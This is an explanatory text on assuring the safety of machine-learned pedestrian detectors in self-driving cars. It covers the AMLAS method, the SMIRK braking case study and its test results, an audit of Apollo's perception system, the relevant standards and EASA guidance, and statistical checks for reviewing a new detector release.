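A team can use a rule that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how much its triggers have yet to find. The chance that the next recorded failure will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past failures that are the only one of their kind. If 50 of 1,000 recorded failures are unique, that chance is about 5 per cent. A manufacturer could use the figure to answer part of the objection and track whether it falls from year to year.

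The estimate covers only failures that set off a trigger. If every sensor misses a man at the kerb and he stays where he is, nobody brakes, the sensors' outputs don't conflict, and the recording isn't saved. Finding such misses requires saving some drives at random and having people label everyone in them, which is slow and mostly yields pedestrians the detector had already found.

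## Safety cases built on data and training records

A team that has corrected its labels and filled the gaps in its training data still has to persuade others that the detector is fit to release. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They start with a claim such as "the car brakes for pedestrians", divide it into smaller claims, and keep dividing until a document or test result supports each one.

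Much of the safety evidence for a programmed component comes from its specification and code. A learned detector has no complete specification and no readable code, so a reviewer examines how the team produced it. This training process review covers the data, labels, settings, training runs, tests and release decision.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, organises the review into six stages. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method using a network that detects stop signs for a self-driving car. The development team writes most of the records while it builds the network, and may have to return to an earlier stage if it finds a problem.

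In the scoping stage, the team describes the component's job, the vehicle around it and the operational design domain (ODD), then works out what the vehicle needs from the component. Paterson and colleagues start with how many stop signs the car will pass per 1,000 miles and how many of those it may miss. The camera records each sign in many frames, so they also consider how many of those frames the detector can get wrong. They arrive at three requirements: to detect signs within 80 metres in 95 per cent of frames, to report a sign that isn't there in less than 1 per cent of frames, and to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

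A reviewer should ask for the calculation behind each figure. At ten frames a second, the limit on false detections allows nearly one false stop sign every ten seconds, which is tolerable only if the car waits for several detections before it brakes. The 95 per cent figure also needs careful wording, because a detector that never finds one sign in twenty can still pass if the team averages over all signs.

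The second stage turns these needs into requirements on the model's measured performance. In the example, average precision must be at least 0.90, including under listed levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign. Those levels make 1,728 combinations. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that a single number rarely captures safe performance, but average precision combines misses, false detections and badly placed boxes into one score. A new version could miss more signs and still score higher because it made fewer false detections, so a reviewer would want a separate limit on misses.

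For data management, the team must show that its data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, and log how it collected them. It divides them into development data, internal test data for the developers, and verification data that the developers never use. In the example, the team has photographs from Germany for a car that will drive in Britain. It removes the signs that Britain doesn't use, merges rare wildlife warnings into one class, and generates extra pictures of heavy rain because it has too few. It also accepts pictures from a different camera with the same resolution and comparable performance. A reviewer would ask how the team compared the cameras, since cameras with the same resolution can produce different pictures at dusk. The team could also miss that every stop sign was photographed in dry weather if it only counts rainy pictures across all signs.

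During model learning, developers record each choice and the reason for it. The example team believes its scenes are similar to those an autonomous truck encounters, so it starts from a network used in such a truck. A reviewer should ask whether anybody tested that belief. The team also trains many candidates and picks one by weighing misses against false detections. If the log covers only the chosen one, a reviewer can't tell how many candidates the team tried, or how much of its good score was luck.

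Model verification needs people and data that played no part in development. The verification data can deliberately over-represent hard cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog. Paterson and colleagues also describe adding artificial fog until the network no longer meets its requirement. The fog level at which it fails is useful only if the team can relate artificial fog to real fog on the roads where the system will operate.

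In the deployment stage, the team checks the model again inside the vehicle. A car's computer may need a compressed version with less precise weights, so the team has to repeat the verification tests on that computer. The defect to look for is a mismatch between the model tested and the model installed. This stage also covers monitoring, and the team repeats it for every update. Paterson and colleagues mention software that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Deployment revealed that the software could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the tissue. Nobody had listed this hazard, and its discovery led to a review of the original hazard analysis.

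### SMIRK, from hazard to data

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a complete AMLAS safety case along with the software, data and test reports. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. Even so, AMLAS required 34 separate items of documentation and evidence.

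SMIRK's radar first detects an object ahead. If the car would reach it within 4 seconds, a small network checks whether the camera picture shows a pedestrian. A second network, the runtime monitor, compresses the relevant part of the picture and then reconstructs it. This network learned from the training pictures, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the object is unfamiliar, and SMIRK rejects the detection. The remaining detections must also pass some simple rules, such as that a pedestrian can't be up in the air, before the car brakes.

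The operational design domain (ODD) is a country road in clear daylight with the sun overhead, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. It therefore doesn't cover a man in a dark coat at dusk.

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which can also be fatal and which the driver cannot prevent. They derived limits on misses, false detections and position errors from these hazards. They took one figure, 93 per cent accuracy within 80 metres, from an example in the AMLAS guidance rather than deriving it from an acceptable number of collisions, and then checked it in their own tests.

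They then wrote 20 requirements for the data and recorded which safety requirement each one supports. For example, the limit on misses within 50 metres depends on the data including pictures of every type of pedestrian in the ODD. Other requirements cover walking speeds, viewing angles, distances from 10 to 100 metres, and boxes no more than 10 per cent larger than necessary.

The simulator has eight human figures, and the researchers recorded each one in 616 scenarios. They trained the network on two men and a woman, and kept a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker for verification. This is a harder test than mixing all eight figures at random. But the data meet the requirement to include every type of pedestrian only when all the sets are counted together, because the network never trained on a child or a road worker.

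The split of the development images into training and validation sets kept frames from the same video together, which avoids near-copies across the two sets. The development log describes only one trained model, so a reviewer can't tell how much the result of a second training run would have differed.

### What SMIRK's test results show

Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the model tested it on 208,884 verification images. The table compares the pedestrian network with and without the monitor.

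| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per picture within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test report | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The last row contradicts Borg and colleagues' conclusion that SMIRK met all its requirements. Their written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1 per cent of sequences, but they judged the results against a limit of 3 per cent. With the monitor, SMIRK meets the 3 per cent limit but not the 1 per cent limit. The discrepancy may be a slip, but an assessor who reads only the conclusion would not find it.

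The monitor reduced false detections as intended, but it also caused 2,762 extra misses, all within 50 metres. Borg and colleagues identify children as the most difficult group and show that SMIRK meets its main limits for them. But in their results by type of pedestrian, 2,546 of the extra misses involved the road worker, probably because no training picture showed anyone in work clothes. If each of the three pedestrian figures appears in a third of the close pictures, SMIRK missed the road worker in about 8 per cent of that figure's close pictures, which is above the 7 per cent limit that SMIRK easily meets on average.

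SMIRK permanently ignores an object once the monitor has rejected it, so a monitor meant to prevent braking for cones and boxes may sometimes prevent braking for a person. However, the car braked at the first opportunity in all four simulated drives with the road worker.

Those drives were among 25 that Borg and colleagues chose from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. The car avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 metres ahead, and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before hitting her. In the other, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car, travelling at 16 metres per second, had hardly slowed when it hit her. Hard braking could have slowed the car considerably in the second or so before they met, and Borg and colleagues don't explain why it slowed so little.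 A reviewer should ask for the recording of that run.

Several claims are unresolved even inside the simulator. The monitor is so unreliable at close range that SMIRK switches it off within 10 metres. All the simulated pedestrians share one radar signature. The network also had few examples of non-pedestrian objects, because the simulated scene contains only what developers add. Borg and colleagues expect the data and deployment stages to change most for a real car, but say they have not worked out how.

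### Auditing a larger system

SMIRK is tiny, and its developers designed it to have a complete safety case. Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, is much larger and built for real roads. In *Safety of Perception Systems for Automated Driving*, Kochanthara, Singh and colleagues (2024) assessed Apollo's perception system for use on a Dutch motorway. They derived 58 safety requirements and checked whether Apollo's design satisfied them.

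It satisfied 38 of the 58, including all those for traditional software, but failed most of those specific to machine learning. The difference is not surprising, because engineers have decades of practice in designing traditional software for safety. The total score alone would mislead a buyer, because the failures are concentrated in the part that recognises pedestrians.

The audit examined Apollo's design but didn't measure how often Apollo misses somebody. A check included in the design can work badly in practice, and a detector can perform well without a recommended safeguard. Source code may show that a camera image passes through a certain network, but an auditor needs the data and training records to find out whether that network was trained on pictures of wheelchair users. With SMIRK, an outsider could trace the problem with the road worker to pictures the developers had left out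 of training.

### What standards and regulators ask for

In 2018 Salay and Czarnecki went through the software requirements of ISO 26262 one by one, adapted them for learned components, and proposed new ones where they found gaps. Standards bodies have since written documents specifically for AI.

ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024, is the main AI safety specification for cars. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component, specify and check each dataset, test and analyse the trained system, write an assurance argument, and keep monitoring the system in use. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It is a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO normally reviews after three years, so its review is due around the end of 2027. Carmakers follow it voluntarily unless a contract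 or a regulator requires it.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, offers guidance for all industries but sets no requirements. It divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and engineers can identify a sufficient set. For Class III, nobody can yet identify a sufficient set. The report helps a team decide early whether a learned component belongs in a safety function. ISO and IEC have been drafting a successor, TS 22440, which is meant to add requirements.

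In its March 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants for "learning assurance", which means showing that they have found and corrected errors in the data and the training, and that the network works well enough on new inputs. Engineers usually draw the development of aircraft software as a V, with design on the way down and testing on the way up. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W, and includes an independent check of both. The guidance covers systems that assist or work with people, but not fully autonomous ones. It is not law, but in November 2025 EASA began a public consultation on turning its approach into formal specifications.

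None of these documents specifies how many pedestrians a detector may miss. A team could keep all the required records and still have no better justification for its target than SMIRK's developers had for 93 per cent.

### Reviewing a release

If a carmaker adds pictures taken at dusk to its training set and wants to replace the detector in its cars, a release review has to establish how the team made the new version, what it does better, and which people it misses that the old one detected.

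The team first fixes and records the images and labels, the code, the library versions, the settings and the random seeds. The reviewer then asks someone else to rebuild the model from these records. If the rebuilt model behaves differently, the records may be incomplete, or some part of the training may not be repeatable even with a fixed seed. If it behaves identically, the reviewer knows what produced the model, but not whether it is safe.

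The team also trains the old and new versions several times with different seeds, to separate the effect of the dusk pictures from luck. The reviewer should ask how many candidates the team trained. In the earlier invented test with 10,000 pedestrians, repeated runs missed 200 people on average, with a standard deviation of about 13. The best of 20 equally good candidates would miss only about 176 by chance.

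A test set gives a biased estimate of a model's performance if anyone has used it to choose or adjust the model. The team should assign whole drives to either the training set or the test set, and keep the test set where developers can't open it. Each time developers change the model in response to test results, the set becomes a less reliable measure of performance. A carmaker that releases four versions a year therefore needs to record new drives for testing regularly.

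The reviewer then compares the versions person by person. Suppose the test gives these results:

| | New version finds | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version found (9,800 people) | 9,655 | 145 |
| Old version missed (200 people) | 185 | 15 |

The new version misses 160 people instead of 200, so it is better overall. It makes 145 new errors, but retraining the old version with a different random seed produces about 160 new errors, so this number alone is no reason for alarm. A rule that allowed no new errors would block almost every release, even one that changed only the random seed.

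Results by condition may still reveal a problem. Suppose the test includes 500 people in dark clothes on wet streets. Reruns of the old version make about 8 new errors among them, with a standard deviation of about 3, while the new version makes 30. If the carmaker has set its limit at three standard deviations above the average rerun, the limit is 17 new errors and the release fails. As with any weak slice, the team should first confirm the result on fresh pictures. It can then collect more pictures from wet streets, retrain with a penalty for losing old correct answers, or keep the old version for now.

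Testing for new errors in small groups requires larger samples. If the new version detects all 200 wheelchair users whom the old version detected in the test, the true rate of new errors for wheelchair users could still be as high as 1.5 per cent (3 divided by 200, by the rule for tests without failures). The team would need about 3,000 such wheelchair users, again with no new errors, to support a limit of 0.1 per cent. A carmaker that can't collect that many should state the weaker limit that its data support.

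A limit on the number of errors treats all errors alike, but a pedestrian whom the detector misses for one frame at 90 metres is in less danger than one it misses for a second at 20 metres. A reviewer should watch every recording of the most dangerous kind of error and write down why the release is acceptable. The carmaker has to set all these limits before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose limits that the new version happens to meet.

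The comparison should cover what the car does as well as what it detects. Waymo's faulty release of August 2025 changed how its cars behaved around school buses that they had evidently recognised, so comparing bounding boxes might not have revealed the fault. Replaying recorded encounters with school buses through both versions would have been more likely to reveal it.

Comparing a new version of a detector with the old one shows only that the new one is no worse. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often judge AI systems against existing systems that were never formally certified. If the old detector was unsafe at dusk, a new version that passes every comparison may be unsafe too, so the carmaker also needs absolute limits. The paper adds that applications built on another company's model can change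 in ways their owners don't control. If a supplier updated a sealed camera unit without notice, the carmaker's safety case would cover a detector that was no longer in its cars. The carmaker's contract should require the supplier to announce each update and provide both versions for testing.

### Can a good process prove a good detector?

A team can complete all six stages of AMLAS and still release a detector that misses people. Borg and colleagues quote the method's own guidance, which states that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements. Critics can also point out that nobody has measured how much the reviews help. Paterson and colleagues cite uses of AMLAS in medicine, cars and wildfire detection, but these show only that teams can carry out the method, not that detectors fail less often after a review.

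Defenders of process evidence reply that it supports test evidence and doesn't replace it. Suppose a detector finds all 3,000 pedestrians in a test, which supports a miss rate below 0.1 per cent. If half of those pedestrians also appear in near-identical training pictures, only the other 1,500 count, and the limit doubles to 0.2 per cent. If the annotators overlooked the same people as the detector, the test may support no useful limit. Repeating the test on the same pictures would reveal neither problem. A reviewer can find the first by checking how the team divided its drives between training and testing, and the second by having other people relabel a sample.

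SMIRK offers some support to both sides. Its developers held formal inspections, separated their data and brought in independent testers, but their monitor still rejected many pictures of a road worker. Because they also published results for each type of pedestrian and a list of who was in the training set, an outsider can find the fault and suggest a likely cause.

The objection remains strong for very rare failures. Nobody can drive the 300 million hours needed to show a rate of one failure in 100 million hours, and a manufacturer may be tempted to offer extensive training records instead. Such records can't do what rigorous development does for programmed software, because they don't link requirements to readable code. If a carmaker's tests support a rate of one failure in 7 million hours, good records make that figure more believable, but they give an assessor no basis for accepting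 a lower rate.

Carmakers could at least measure whether their reviews work. Before each release, reviewers would write down how many new errors they expect in each condition, and engineers would later compare those predictions with recordings from the fleet, including drives saved at random. If new errors kept appearing mostly in conditions the reviewers had passed, the carmaker would know its reviewers were checking the wrong things.
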